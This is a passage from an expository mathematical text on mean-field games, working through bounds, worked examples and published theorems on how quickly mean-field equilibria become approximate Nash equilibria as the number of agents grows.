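Given everyone's state at step $h$, the agents choose their actions and move independently, so the next empirical distribution is an average of $N$ independent draws. As with the share of heads in $N$ coin flips, the share of agents in any one state varies by chance, with a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$, which is 0.05 for 100 agents. Summing over states, the expected distance between the next distribution and its mean is at most $c/\sqrt N$, where we can take $c=\sqrt{|S|}$. The same bound applies to $e_0$, since the starting states are independent draws from $\mu_0$.

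This step assumes that no shock hits all agents at once, because the effect of such a shock, like a storm that sends everybody home, does not average out however many agents there are. It also relies on fixing the current states first. Given only the start of the game, the agents are not independent, because they have all been reacting to the same crowd, so the argument goes one step at a time instead of applying the law of large numbers directly to step $h$.

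If all N agents followed $\pi$, the mean of the next distribution would be exactly $\Gamma(\hat\mu_h,\pi_h)$. Agent 1 may deviate from $\pi$, but it accounts for only $1/N$ of the average, and two probability distributions are at most 2 apart in this norm, so its direct effect on the mean is at most $2/N$. This bound assumes that every agent has the same weight in the population distribution.

Some error is inherited from step $h$, where the population's distribution already differs from the flow. The update map multiplies this distance by at most $L$. If transitions are Lipschitz, $L$ is at most $1+L_P$, where the 1 accounts for agents starting the step in a different distribution of states from the flow, and $L_P$ accounts for transition probabilities responding to that distribution instead of the flow.

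Together these give

$$e_{h+1}\le L\,e_h+\frac{c}{\sqrt N}+\frac2N.$$

From $N=4$ onward, $2/N$ is no larger than $1/\sqrt N$, so a slightly larger $c$ absorbs it. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives

$$e_h\le\frac{c}{\sqrt N}\big(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^h\big).$$

If $L=1$, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if $L$ exceeds 1, it grows exponentially.

An agent's reward also depends on its own state, so the next quantity to control is where the deviator ends up. Compare it with a lone agent that uses the same policy $\pi'$ against the fixed flow $\mu^\pi$. Let $d_h$ be the distance between the distributions of their states at step $h$. Both start from $\mu_0$, so $d_0=0$. Applying the same transition probabilities to two distributions never moves them further apart, and the error in the crowd changes the deviator's transition probabilities by at most $L_P$ times its size.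 Hence

$$d_{h+1}\le d_h+L_P\,e_h.$$

This again uses Lipschitz transitions. If the transitions ignore the crowd, $d_h$ is always zero. The Lipschitz condition holds in every state and for every possible crowd, so the bound doesn't depend on how the deviator's state is correlated with the crowd's error. Such correlation can arise, for instance, when an unusually dense crowd pushes the deviator into a particular state.

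The final step converts these distances into rewards. At step $h$, the crowd's error changes the deviator's expected reward by at most $L_R\,e_h$, provided that rewards are Lipschitz. The difference in its own state changes it by at most $d_h/2$, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Summing over the horizon,

$$a_N\le\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\Big(L_R\,e_h+\tfrac12 d_h\Big).$$

When the game and its horizon are fixed, every term on the right is of order $1/\sqrt N$ or smaller, and so is the transfer error. The same constants work for every $\pi$, so one calculation covers every policy an algorithm might produce. In a stationary game, where the population starts from the stationary distribution of $\pi$, the sum runs over infinitely many steps and its terms have weights $\gamma^h$.

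If agent 1 also follows $\pi$, all agents have the same expected reward. Agent 1's expected reward therefore equals the population average, which depends only on $\hat\mu_h$ and $\pi_h$, so we can bound its error without tracking $d_h$.

These bounds are a form of *propagation of chaos*, the tendency of weakly interacting agents to become nearly independent as their number grows. Each agent responds to the crowd, but the distribution of a large crowd stays close to a path known in advance, so the agents' responses carry little information about one another.

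### How much the bound gives away

The two-room game shows how cautious this estimate can be. In that game an agent's reward is the share of the population in the other room, so it never counts itself. Its transitions ignore the crowd, and the agents therefore move independently throughout. Among N agents, any policy earns exactly $(N-1)/N$ times what it earns in the mean-field game, and so

$$E_N(\pi)=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)E(\pi).$$

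With 100 agents, exploitability is 0.526, compared with 0.531 in the mean-field game, so agents have slightly less to gain by deviating in the finite game.

The recursion gives a much weaker result. Here $L=\tfrac12$ and $L_R=\tfrac12$, and luck and the deviator together add at most about 0.10 per step. Everyone starts in the left room, so $e_0=0$. The bound is then about 0.10 on $e_1$, 0.15 on $e_2$, and 0.25 on $2a_N$.

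| Two-room game, 100 agents | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual difference between $E$ and $E_N$ | 0.005 |
| $2a_N$, computed exactly | 0.028 |
| Bound on $2a_N$ from the recursion | 0.25 |

Most of the loss comes from taking absolute values. The other room is sometimes fuller than expected and sometimes emptier, and these errors cancel on average because the reward is linear in the room's share. But the recursion adds up only the sizes of the errors, not their signs.

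A large bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy will do badly in the finite game, since the bound may be large because of the method of proof. Simulating the finite game for a particular policy and N can give a much better estimate of the transfer error, but only for the deviations tested.

### What happens without continuity

Without the Lipschitz assumptions, low exploitability may not give an approximate Nash equilibrium among $N$ agents. Consider a version of the two-option game in which option A costs 1 unless exactly half the population chooses it. If everyone plays $p=\tfrac12$ in the mean-field game, the population splits exactly in half, option A costs nothing, and exploitability is zero.

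Among 100 agents, an agent who chooses A finds an exact split only about 8% of the time. Option A therefore has an average cost of 0.92, and an agent gains about 0.46 by always choosing B. As the number of agents grows, an exact split becomes less likely and the gain approaches 0.5. The transfer inequality still holds, but $2a_N$ is about 1.84, while no deviation in this game can gain more than 1.

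The argument as it stands also doesn't cover the beach game. The game's crowding term $-\log\mu(s)$ becomes infinitely steep as a position empties, so it has no Lipschitz constant. In the N-agent game, an agent's own presence makes the share at its position at least $1/N$, which caps this term at $\log N$. One could still prove a bound if the flow kept the share at every reachable position above some positive minimum, but the proof would need a separate argument for the rare occasions when the actual population's share falls below that minimum.

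The Lipschitz condition is stronger than necessary. The same argument works whenever small changes in the crowd have uniformly small effects, even if those effects are not bounded in proportion to the changes, though the error may then shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$.

### The general theorem

*Risk-averse mean field games*, by Ziteng Cheng and Sebastian Jaimungal, gives a general form of the result for finite horizons. It allows states and actions to vary continuously instead of coming from finite lists, as long as the set of actions is compact and the agents' states do not spread out without limit.

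The theorem applies to any mean-field flow of states and actions, which is a sequence of joint distributions consistent with the transition probabilities. Such a flow determines a policy, because the distribution at each step specifies how often agents in a given state take each action. If all N agents follow this policy, each agent's exploitability in the N-agent game differs from the mean-field exploitability by at most an error term that goes to zero as N grows.

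The error term depends on N, on how large the costs can be and on how smoothly the game responds to changes in the crowd, but not on the starting flow, so the theorem applies to good and bad policies alike. The deviating agent may also observe the state of every other agent, whereas the deviators in the recursion above observe only their own.

An agent may try to minimise something more general than its expected cost. For example, a risk-averse agent might minimise the average cost of its worst 10% of outcomes. This complicates the definition of exploitability, and Cheng and Jaimungal use two versions. *End exploitability* is the usual version, which compares following the policy with playing a best response from the start. *Total exploitability* adds up what an agent loses at each step by following the policy for that step and playing optimally afterwards.

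The two are equal for expected rewards. In the two-room game, a conforming agent loses 3/8 at the first step by not always crossing, another 5/32 on average at the second, and nothing at the last. The total is 17/32, which matches the exploitability found earlier.

End exploitability and total exploitability can differ for a risk-averse agent. An agent that cares only about its worst outcomes can, after a lucky start, play carelessly without affecting its overall score. Its end exploitability may then be zero, even though its total exploitability includes the loss from careless play. The theorem bounds the difference between the finite game and the mean-field game for both measures.

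Cheng and Jaimungal describe this kind of approximation as well established for expected costs, at least when the flow is an equilibrium. Their theorem extends it to flows that are not equilibria and to risk-averse agents. The error term has an explicit formula that one can in principle evaluate for a given N. Part of the error term comes from a deliberately general estimate of how fast empirical distributions converge, which they say could be improved considerably. They also prove a converse, which goes from finite games to mean-field games.

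### Theorems that start from an exact equilibrium

Much of the earlier theory starts with a policy that is already a mean-field equilibrium. In *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016) study games that never end, with general state spaces and possibly unbounded costs. They prove that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a number $N(\varepsilon)$ such that the mean-field equilibrium policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium in every game with at least $N(\varepsilon)$ agents. The policies and deviations in this theorem depend only on time and an agent's own state.

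The proof follows the same outline as the recursion, but with limits instead of bounds. The empirical distribution converges to the equilibrium flow at each step, even if one agent deviates. The costs of conforming and deviating then converge to their mean-field values.

Even if the cost of each fixed deviation converges, agents might still gain by choosing a different deviation for each N. Saldi and colleagues therefore allow the deviating policy to vary with N and prove that the difference between its cost in the N-agent game and in the mean-field game still goes to zero. The maximum over $\pi'$ in the definition of $a_N$ also covers deviations that vary with N.

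The last step of the proof is to choose, for each N, a deviation within $\varepsilon/3$ of the best one. Once N is large enough, the remaining errors for this deviation and for the conforming policy total at most $2\varepsilon/3$. The proof uses the optimality of the equilibrium policy only at this stage. If the policy were only within $\delta$ of optimal against its own flow, the same argument would make it a $(\delta+\varepsilon)$-Nash equilibrium for large N, so the argument does not require an exact equilibrium, although the theorem is stated only for exact equilibria.

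A more serious limitation is that the theorem gives no convergence rate. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $N(\varepsilon)$ could be 200 or a trillion. The theorem justifies studying the mean-field game as a limit, but it doesn't establish that a policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium in a market with 5,000 traders.

In general state spaces, the policy must also be continuous. If drivers brake as soon as they pass a certain point on a road, and many of them are close to that point, moving each one by a metre could change what most of them do. Two populations in nearly the same positions could therefore behave very differently. This problem does not arise when there are finitely many separate states. Saldi and colleagues give an example where it is enough that each state always has a single best action, but they consider it difficult to find a condition that works for games in general.

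A theorem that starts from an exact equilibrium can still give a rate. Cecchin and Fischer (2017), in *Probabilistic Approach to Finite State Mean Field Games*, study agents who move between finitely many states in continuous time. They show that if transition rates and costs are Lipschitz in the population distribution, a solution of the mean-field game yields an ε-Nash equilibrium among N agents, with $\varepsilon$ at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$.

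The proof uses a *coupling*, which pairs each agent in the finite game with an imaginary partner in the mean-field game and subjects both to the same random events. Each agent and its partner start in the same state. They separate only when the difference between the real agents' distribution and the mean-field flow causes one to jump and the other to stay, or sends them to different states. The imaginary partners are independent of each other, so their empirical distribution is within order $1/\sqrt N$ of the flow. The Lipschitz conditions then limit how often the real agents separate from their partners.

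## How fast does the guarantee tighten as agents are added?

The explicit bounds so far fall like $1/\sqrt N$, so halving them takes four times as many agents. The actual gain from deviating can fall much faster, more slowly, or not at all. The two-option game helps explain why, because we can compute its finite-game exploitability exactly.

### Exact values in the two-option game

Suppose everyone plays $p=\tfrac12$, choosing between A and B by flipping a fair coin. The best response is to always choose B and receive 0. A conforming agent chooses A half the time, and then pays the cost of whatever uneven split the crowd happens to produce. If $f$ is symmetric around zero, that expected cost doesn't depend on which option the agent itself chose, so

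$$E_N(\tfrac12)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat x)\big],$$

where $\hat x$ is the share of heads in $N$ coin flips, minus one half. It has mean zero and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt N)$. With $f(x)=x^2$ the expected cost is just the variance, $1/(4N)$, which makes the exploitability $1/(8N)$.

| $f(x)$ | $E_N(\tfrac12)$ for large $N$ | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Agents needed to cut it to a tenth |
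|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^4$ | $3/(32N^2)$ | 0.0000093 | 0.0000000009 | 3.2 times as many |
| $x^2$ | $1/(8N)$ | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 | 10 times |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | $0.20/N^{1/2}$ | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 100 times |
| $\sqrt{\lvert x\rvert}$ | $0.29/N^{1/4}$ | 0.090 | 0.029 | 10,000 times |
| 1 unless $x=0$ | tends to 1/2 | 0.46 | 0.496 | no number suffices |

The mean-field exploitability is zero in every row, but the rows differ in how steeply $f$ rises from zero. A crowd of 10,000 typically differs from an even split by about 0.005. Squaring that gives 0.000025, while taking its square root gives 0.07. In general, if $f$ grows like $|x|^k$ near zero, the gain from deviating falls like $N^{-k/2}$.

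Something similar holds well beyond this game. Write $R(\mu)$ for the reward of some action when the crowd is $\mu$, and treat $\mu$ as a single number to keep the notation light. If $R$ has a bounded second derivative, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat\mu)]-R(\mu)\approx R'(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu-\mu]+\tfrac12R''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu-\mu)^2\big].$$

Random fluctuations in the crowd average to zero in the first term, leaving only the deviator's own weight of $1/N$. The second term is a variance, also of order $1/N$, so the transfer error in a smooth one-shot game is of order $1/N$. The same expansion applies at each step of a game with finitely many states and a fixed horizon if rewards and transition probabilities both vary smoothly with the crowd. Bounds that assume only a Lipschitz condition are of order $1/\sqrt N$, because that condition allows kinks, where upward and downward errors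 do not cancel.

A kink in $f$ slows the rate only if the crowd is near it. With $f(x)=|x|$, the kink is at the even split. When $p=0.4$, a large crowd almost never crosses that point, and the transfer error falls like $1/N$. The slow rate appears at $p=\tfrac12$, which is the equilibrium.

At the game's other equilibrium, $p=0$, everyone chooses B. An agent who switches to A is the only one there and incurs a loss of $f(\tfrac1N-\tfrac12)$, which is positive for any $N$ above 2. Nobody can gain by deviating, so $E_N(0)=0$, even for the function with a jump. Two equilibria of the same game can therefore look identical in the mean-field calculation even though, with 100 agents, one is an exact Nash equilibrium and the other lets an agent gain 0.46 by deviating.

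The difference is that agents at $p=0$ strictly prefer their current action, while agents at $p=\tfrac12$ are indifferent. Suppose everyone in a one-shot game picks the same action, and every other action would earn at least $m$ less in the mean-field game. Moving to $N$ agents changes the payoff difference between two actions by at most $2a_N$. Once $2a_N$ is below $m$, no agent can gain by deviating, so the exploitability is exactly zero. An equilibrium in which agents randomise has no such margin, because they must be indifferent between the actions they randomise over.

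### Upper bounds for games with many steps

For finite horizons, Yardim and colleagues prove that a mean-field equilibrium policy has a finite-game exploitability of order

$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L}\quad\text{if }L\ne1,\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^3}{\sqrt N}\quad\text{if }L=1.$$

Their assumptions are the same as for the recursion in the previous section. The fraction on the left is the sum $1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}$ from that recursion, and it stays below $1/(1-L)$ if $L$ is less than 1. One factor of $H$ comes from adding up rewards over the game, and the other from the deviator's own state, which drifts a little further from its mean-field counterpart at every step.

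The exponent of $N$ is always one half, so $L$ and $H$ affect only the constant in front, but that constant can be enormous. The table shows how many agents it takes to bring the bound down to a tenth of the maximum total reward, both for $H=10$, where an agent can earn at most 10, and for a game twice as long. All the hidden constants are set to 1.

| | $H=10$ | $H=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L=0.5$ | 40,000 | 160,000 |
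| $L=1$ | 1 million | 16 million |
| $L=1.5$ | 130 million | 1.8 trillion |

These numbers describe the bound, and the actual gain may be tiny with far fewer agents. They also assume that the hidden constants are 1, which is a guess. For the two-room game, which has two states and three steps, the explicit constants in the appendix of Yardim and colleagues give a bound of about $41/\sqrt N+4/N$ on the part of the exploitability that comes from the finite population. With 100 agents this bound is 4.2, but nobody can earn more than 3 in the whole game, and the true difference between the two exploitabilities is 0.005. The bound is loose partly because their general formula for $L$ gives 2 in this game, even though the transitions don't depend on the crowd and so no policy can push two distributions further apart.

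The bound is much better when transitions don't depend on the crowd. As in the two-room game, the agents then move independently, so the crowd is as close to its flow at step 10 as at step 1. Each step contributes an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ through the rewards, for a total of order $H/\sqrt N$. With $H=10$ and constants of 1, bringing the bound down to a tenth of the maximum reward takes 100 agents instead of a million. The standard convergence results for fictitious play assume such transitions, so the better bound applies to many of the policies it produces, as long as the rewards are Lipschitz.

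For stationary games, Yardim and colleagues obtain a bound of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$, which is the $H^3$ bound with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $H$. With constants of 1, reducing the bound to a tenth of the maximum reward again takes a million agents at $\gamma=0.9$, and 10 billion at $\gamma=0.99$. The theorem requires the update map to be *non-expansive* under every policy, meaning that it never increases the distance between two distributions.

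The recursion also gives some idea of what happens without that condition. Errors in the crowd can grow like $L^t$, while the weight on future rewards falls like $\gamma^t$. If $\gamma L<1$, the discounting wins, and the bound is still of order $1/\sqrt N$. If $\gamma L>1$, the errors grow until they reach 2, the largest distance possible, which takes about $\log\sqrt N/\log L$ steps. Only rewards after that point are completely unprotected, and discounting them gives a bound of order

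$$N^{-\log(1/\gamma)/(2\log L)}.$$

For $L=1.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the exponent is about 0.13, so halving the bound requires about 200 times as many agents. At $\gamma=0.99$, the exponent is about 0.012, and halving the bound requires about $10^{24}$ times as many agents, too many for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

### Rates in other settings

Researchers have proved rates for several other kinds of games. Cecchin and Fischer mention two earlier results for the games they study, in which agents move between finitely many states in continuous time. Gomes and colleagues (2013) let agents choose their transition rates directly and obtained $1/\sqrt N$, and Basna and colleagues (2014) obtained $1/N$ under stronger assumptions. Carmona and Delarue (2013) studied agents who move continuously through $d$-dimensional space under random noise.

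*Equilibrium in Functional Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interaction* (Abi Jaber, Neuman and Voß, 2026) treats a general class of games with quadratic costs, including one in which traders sell off large positions. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) models traders who buy stocks they expect to join an index, because index funds will soon have to buy them too. In *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Yang, 2026), only some of the agents act at each step.

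| Setting | Main assumptions | Order of the bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states, continuous time | Transition rates and costs Lipschitz in the crowd | $N^{-1/2}$ | Cecchin and Fischer |
| The same | Roughly, transition rates linear in the agent's control and strictly convex costs | $N^{-1}$ | Basna and colleagues |
| Noisy movement in $d$ dimensions | Drift linear in the control, Lipschitz derivatives | $N^{-1/(d+4)}$ | Carmona and Delarue |
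| Selling off large positions | Quadratic costs, average signal within $\sqrt{h(N)}$ of its limit | the larger of $N^{-1}$ and $\sqrt{h(N)}$ | Abi Jaber and colleagues |
| Trading ahead of index funds | Quadratic costs, average belief within $b_N$ of its limit | $(N^{-1}+b_N)^2$ | Fiechtner and Blanchet |
| Only some agents act at each step | Lipschitz rewards and transitions, errors that shrink at every step | $N^{-1/2}$, if a fixed share acts | Yang |

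All the entries in the table are upper bounds, and some of the differences between them reflect the method of proof, so the table isn't a ranking of games from easy to hard.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

Even with finitely many states, the number of agents needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of states, because the expected distance between the empirical distribution and its mean can be as large as $\sqrt{|S|/N}$. (The constants of Yardim and colleagues contain $|S|$ instead of its square root, which makes the number of agents grow like $|S|^2$.) If the states are cells of a grid with each side divided into 10, there are 10 states on a line, 100 in a square and 1,000 in a cube.

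In a continuous space, the sum of absolute differences isn't useful. A finite number of agents occupy isolated points, so the distance from their distribution to a smooth one is always 2, however many agents there are. The usual replacement is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the mass of one distribution has to move, on average, to turn it into the other.

How quickly this distance can fall depends on the dimension of the space. If $N$ agents are spread over a cube with sides of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, balls of radius $r$ around them cover a total volume of at most a constant times $Nr^d$. So if $r$ is well below $N^{-1/d}$, most of the cube lies further than $r$ from every agent. Turning a uniform distribution into the agents' distribution therefore means moving most of the mass by a distance of order $N^{-1/d}$, even if the agents are perfectly spaced. In one dimension,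 this is smaller than the $1/\sqrt N$ distance due to chance. In three or more dimensions it is larger, and in ten dimensions halving the $N^{-1/d}$ distance takes about a thousand times as many agents.

Carmona and Delarue's exponent, $1/(d+4)$, gives slower convergence than this geometric argument requires. Halving their bound takes 32 times as many agents in one dimension, 128 times in three and about 16,000 times in ten.

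The guarantee tightens faster in some high-dimensional games. The Wasserstein distance covers rewards that can respond to any feature of the crowd, however local, but many models use only an average. Suppose a bird in a flock cares about the average velocity of the others. The average of $N$ independent velocities differs from its expected value by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, whether in three dimensions or thirty. The relevant dimension is therefore the dimension of the information about the crowd that affects rewards and transitions. If they have a Lipschitz dependence on only a few averages of the crowd, the familiar $1/\sqrt N$ rate returns.

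### Faster rates when agents choose amounts

In the two-option game, a tiny change in payoffs can move the best response from a coin flip to always choosing B. Traders and producers usually choose quantities, and a tiny change in payoffs shifts their best quantity only slightly. This difference affects how much an agent can gain by deviating.

For example, let each of $N$ producers choose an output $u$ between 0 and 1. The price is $1-m$, where $m$ is the average output, and producing $u$ costs $u^2/2$. In the mean-field game a producer cannot affect the price, so its best output is $1-m$, and the equilibrium is for everyone to produce $\tfrac12$. Among $N$ producers, each one does lower the price slightly by producing more. If the others all produce $\tfrac12$, its best output works out as

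$$\frac12-\frac{1}{2(N+2)},$$

and switching to it gains only

$$E_N=\frac{1}{8N(N+2)}.$$

With 100 producers, the best output is 0.495 and the gain is 0.000012. The transfer error in this game is $1/(2N)$, so the inequality from the previous section guarantees only that the gain is at most 0.01.

The inequality is weak here because it treats the error in the conforming reward and the error in the best response's reward as unrelated, when the two policies, and therefore their errors, are almost the same. Because a smooth reward function has zero slope at its maximum, an error of order $1/N$ in the equilibrium output causes a loss of order $1/N^2$.

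The index-trading result has the same form. In the model of Fiechtner and Blanchet, traders hold different beliefs about which stocks will join the index, and trade continuously before and after the announcement. Each trader follows a schedule computed from the mean-field game. The schedule depends on the trader's beliefs, the time and the announcement, but not on the other traders' observed actions. Trading rates, holdings and price effects in the finite-game equilibrium differ from those in the mean-field game by order $1/N+b_N$, where $b_N$ is the distance between the average belief of the $N$ traders and that of the infinite population. The bound on the gain from deviating is of order $(1/N+b_N)^2$. It falls like $1/N^2$ if the average beliefs match exactly. If the traders are a random sample, $b_N$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the bound falls like $1/N$.

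This result assumes that traders start with no holdings and that earlier trades have left no effect on prices. It also assumes that the combined weight of the traders stays fixed as $N$ grows, so each one becomes smaller. If new traders of the same size were added to the same market instead, their combined effect on prices would grow, and this mean-field game would not be the limit.

Abi Jaber and colleagues give a bound that appears to shrink more slowly, the larger of $1/N$ and $\sqrt{h(N)}$, where $h(N)$ bounds the mean squared difference between the average of the agents' individual signals and its limit. In one of their examples, where agents sell off positions, the rate depends on how quickly the average starting position converges. If starting positions are drawn independently, $h(N)$ is of order $1/N$ and the bound is of order $1/\sqrt N$. The bound is of order $1/N$ only if $h(N)$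 falls at least as fast as $1/N^2$, as it does when everyone starts with the same position.

This bound is probably loose. The paper also proves that each agent's equilibrium strategy in the finite game differs from its mean-field strategy by an amount of the same order as the bound. Because the costs are quadratic, the argument from the production game suggests that the gain from deviating is closer to the square of the bound, which would be $1/N$ for independent starting positions.

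Adding a bonus for randomising has a similar effect in games with a few discrete options, since it makes the best response change gradually. If each agent's reward in the two-option game with $f(x)=|x|$ also includes $\eta$ times the entropy of its choice, the coin flip is still an equilibrium of the mean-field game. Let $c$ be the expected cost of option A among $N$ agents. When $c$ is small compared with $\eta$, the gain from deviating is about $c^2/(8\eta)$ instead of $c/2$. With 100 agents and $\eta=0.05$, the gain is about 0.004 instead of 0.020, and it falls like $1/N$. But an agent whose reward doesn't include the bonus can still gain 0.020.

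### When only some agents act

Most of these theorems assume that all agents choose an action at every step. Drivers, customers and delivery vehicles don't behave like this, because many of them are waiting or in transit at any given moment. In Yang's model, $B$ of the $N$ agents act at each step while the others stay put or drift according to separate transition probabilities. The theorem bounds the gain from deviating by $C/\sqrt N$, provided that

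$$\alpha=\frac BN(\rho+L_P)+\Big(1-\frac BN\Big)(\rho_0+L_0)<1.$$

For acting agents, $\rho$ measures how much of the difference between two agents in different states survives one step, and $L_P$ measures how strongly their transitions respond to the crowd. For idle agents, $\rho_0$ and $L_0$ measure the same two things. In effect, $\alpha$ replaces $L$ in the recursion, so an error in the crowd shrinks at every step to at most $\alpha$ times its previous size.

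Yang states that $C$ does not depend on $B$, which would make the guarantee equally good whether one agent acts at a time or all of them do. The proof doesn't quite support this, because its constant contains the factor $(2-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, and $\alpha$ depends on the share of agents who act. Suppose idle agents stay where they are, so that $\rho_0=1$ and $L_0=0$, and let $\rho+L_P=\tfrac12$. The factor is then 3 if everyone acts, 5 if half of them do, 201 if one agent in 100 does, and about 20,000 if one in 10,000 does. If only one agent acts at a time, the factor grows in proportion to $N$, and the bound gets worse as agents are added.

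A different proof may well recover the $1/\sqrt N$ rate. When one agent moves at a time, each step changes the distribution by at most order $1/N$, and its effect lasts for roughly $N$ steps. Independent random errors partly cancel, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt N$ times the size of one, which gives $\sqrt N\times1/N=1/\sqrt N$. The existing proof instead assumes as much random error at each step as if all the agents had moved, and adds up the errors as if none of them cancelled.

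Yang's simulations fit this estimate. In one game, agents arrive one at a time and each permanently chooses one of five resources, each of which loses value as more agents use it. The distance between the predicted and actual population distributions fell from 0.019 with 50 agents to 0.003 with 2,000. With 40 times as many agents, the distance shrank by a factor of about six, as $1/\sqrt N$ predicts. The simulations did not measure how much an agent could gain by deviating.

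## When does the guarantee need exponentially many agents?

The upper bounds for games with many steps grow like $L^H$ when $L$ exceeds 1. Yardim and colleagues show that a tighter proof could not remove this exponential growth. They construct a game with six states, two actions, and Lipschitz rewards and transitions, whose mean-field equilibrium remains highly exploitable among $N$ agents unless $N$ is exponential in $H$.

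### The herding game

At even steps of the game, every agent is in one of two states, Left or Right, and chooses action A or B. It then moves to one of four states, one for each combination of side and action. At odd steps, every agent collects a reward in its current state and then returns to Left or Right.

The agents have no control over which side they return to. If a share $x$ of the population was on the left, each agent independently goes to Left with probability

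$$\omega(x)=\tfrac12+8\,(x-\tfrac12),$$

or with probability 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. So if 51% of the agents were on the left, each agent now goes left with probability 58%. Above 56.25%, they all go left. Once the whole population is on one side, it stays there for the rest of the game.

The main part of the reward is a bet on which side is larger. An agent who chose A receives the size of its own side, and an agent who chose B receives the size of the other side, each divided by the size of the larger side. If the population splits evenly, an agent receives 1 for either action. If everyone is on one side, an agent receives 1 for A and 0 for B.

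There are also two small terms, which serve only to give the game a single equilibrium. One has weight $\alpha$ and favours whichever action fewer agents on the same side have chosen. The other gives a payoff of $\beta$ for choosing B at an odd step. The main part has weight $1-\alpha-\beta$.

In the mean-field game, exactly half the population starts on each side. Since $\omega(\tfrac12)=\tfrac12$, the split stays even forever, whatever policy the agents follow. The main part of the reward therefore pays 1 for either action, and only the $\alpha$ term can make an agent prefer one to the other. If most agents on a side chose A, B would be better, and vice versa, so in equilibrium each side must divide equally between A and B. At odd steps, the best action is B because of the $\beta$ term. The only mean-field equilibrium is therefore to flip a fair coin in Left and Right and to choose B elsewhere.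 (This ignores what the policy prescribes in states that nobody visits, and assumes that $H$ is even, so that a reward follows every coin flip.)

### How a chance imbalance takes over

Among $N$ agents, the starting split is almost never exactly even. As with the coin flips in the two-option game, the share on the left typically differs from one half by about $1/(2\sqrt N)$. The transition rule multiplies this imbalance by eight every two steps. If 50.5% of 10,000 agents start on the left, about 54% will be there after two steps, about 82% after four, and all of them after six.

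Chance also adds a new error of order $1/\sqrt N$ each time, which may counteract the growth in the imbalance. Yardim and colleagues therefore prove a slightly weaker statement: if the imbalance starts at $1/(2\sqrt N)$ or more, then with probability at least 0.9 it grows at least fivefold every two steps until everybody is on the same side. The expected number of steps this takes is at most of order $\log N$, since multiplying the number of agents by 25 makes the initial imbalance only five times smaller.

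After that, an agent who flips a coin earns 1/2 on average at each odd step, while an agent who always chooses A earns 1. Always choosing A is also better before the population has finished tipping, because an agent is more likely than not to be on the larger side. If the larger side contains a share $q$ of the population, the gain over flipping a coin is

$$\frac{2\,(q-\tfrac12)^2}{q}$$

per odd step, leaving out the two small terms. This is 0.0001 when $q$ is 50.5%, about 0.25 at 82%, and 0.5 at 100%. Over the whole game, the deviator gains about $H/4$, minus an amount of order $\log N$ for the time it takes the population to tip.

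The resulting theorem is that either $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, or the exploitability of the mean-field equilibrium policy among $N$ agents is at least of order $H$. No agent can gain more than order $H$ in a game of $H$ steps, so for smaller $N$ the exploitability is as large as possible, up to a constant factor. $2^H$ is about a million for $H=20$ and about a trillion for $H=40$.

These figures leave out the constants in the proof. With them, the lower bound at $N=2^H$ is positive only when $H$ exceeds about 2,200. But the game is simple enough to trace directly. The table does this from an imbalance of exactly $1/(2\sqrt N)$, ignoring later chance errors and the two small reward terms.

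| Agents | Step by which everyone is on one side | Gain in 20 steps (maximum reward 10) | Gain in 40 steps (maximum reward 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| 1 trillion | 14 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| $10^{18}$ | 20 | 0.02 | 5.0 |

In the 20-step game, replacing a million agents with a trillion only halves the gain, so the theorem's $2^H$ is conservative here. Yardim and colleagues also state, without giving the construction, that the 2 can be replaced with a number arbitrarily close to the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities in a more complicated game.

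The mean-field calculation fails here because it omits an initial error of order $1/\sqrt N$, which the game then amplifies. The deviator's own weight in the population doesn't contribute to the failure, because actions don't affect where any agent goes.

### Discounted games

In a stationary game, the same mechanism changes the exponent of $N$, but the herding rule above would create more than one equilibrium, because a population entirely on the left would also reproduce itself. Yardim and colleagues therefore reverse the rule, so that agents tend to move to the side opposite the majority. Only an even split is then stationary, but a finite population swings from side to side, and with high probability the swings at least double every two steps until they involve everyone who is moving at that time.

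Starting from $1/\sqrt N$, it takes about $\log_2\sqrt N$ doublings for the swings to reach full size, or $\log_2 N$ steps. An agent who always bets on its own side then gains a constant amount every two steps. But by that time discounting has multiplied the value of those gains by

$$\gamma^{\log_2 N}=N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}.$$

The theorem shows that the exploitability is at least of this order for any $\gamma$ between $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.71) and 1. The exponent is then smaller than one half, so the exploitability falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$.

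Doubling the number of agents delays the full swings by one step, which multiplies the bound by $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, halving the bound takes 6.6 doublings, or about 96 times as many agents. At $\gamma=0.99$, it takes 69 doublings, or about $6\times10^{20}$ times as many agents. At the $1/\sqrt N$ rate, halving the bound would take four times as many agents in both cases.

The theorem describes a different game for each $N$, because the proof makes the weight $\alpha$ shrink exponentially as agents are added. Shrinking $\alpha$ looks unnecessary. When the other agents flip coins, A and B have the same expected payoff from the $\alpha$ term, so a deviator loses nothing from that term by always choosing A. The same argument should therefore work for a single game with a fixed $\alpha$.

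### A better policy in the same game

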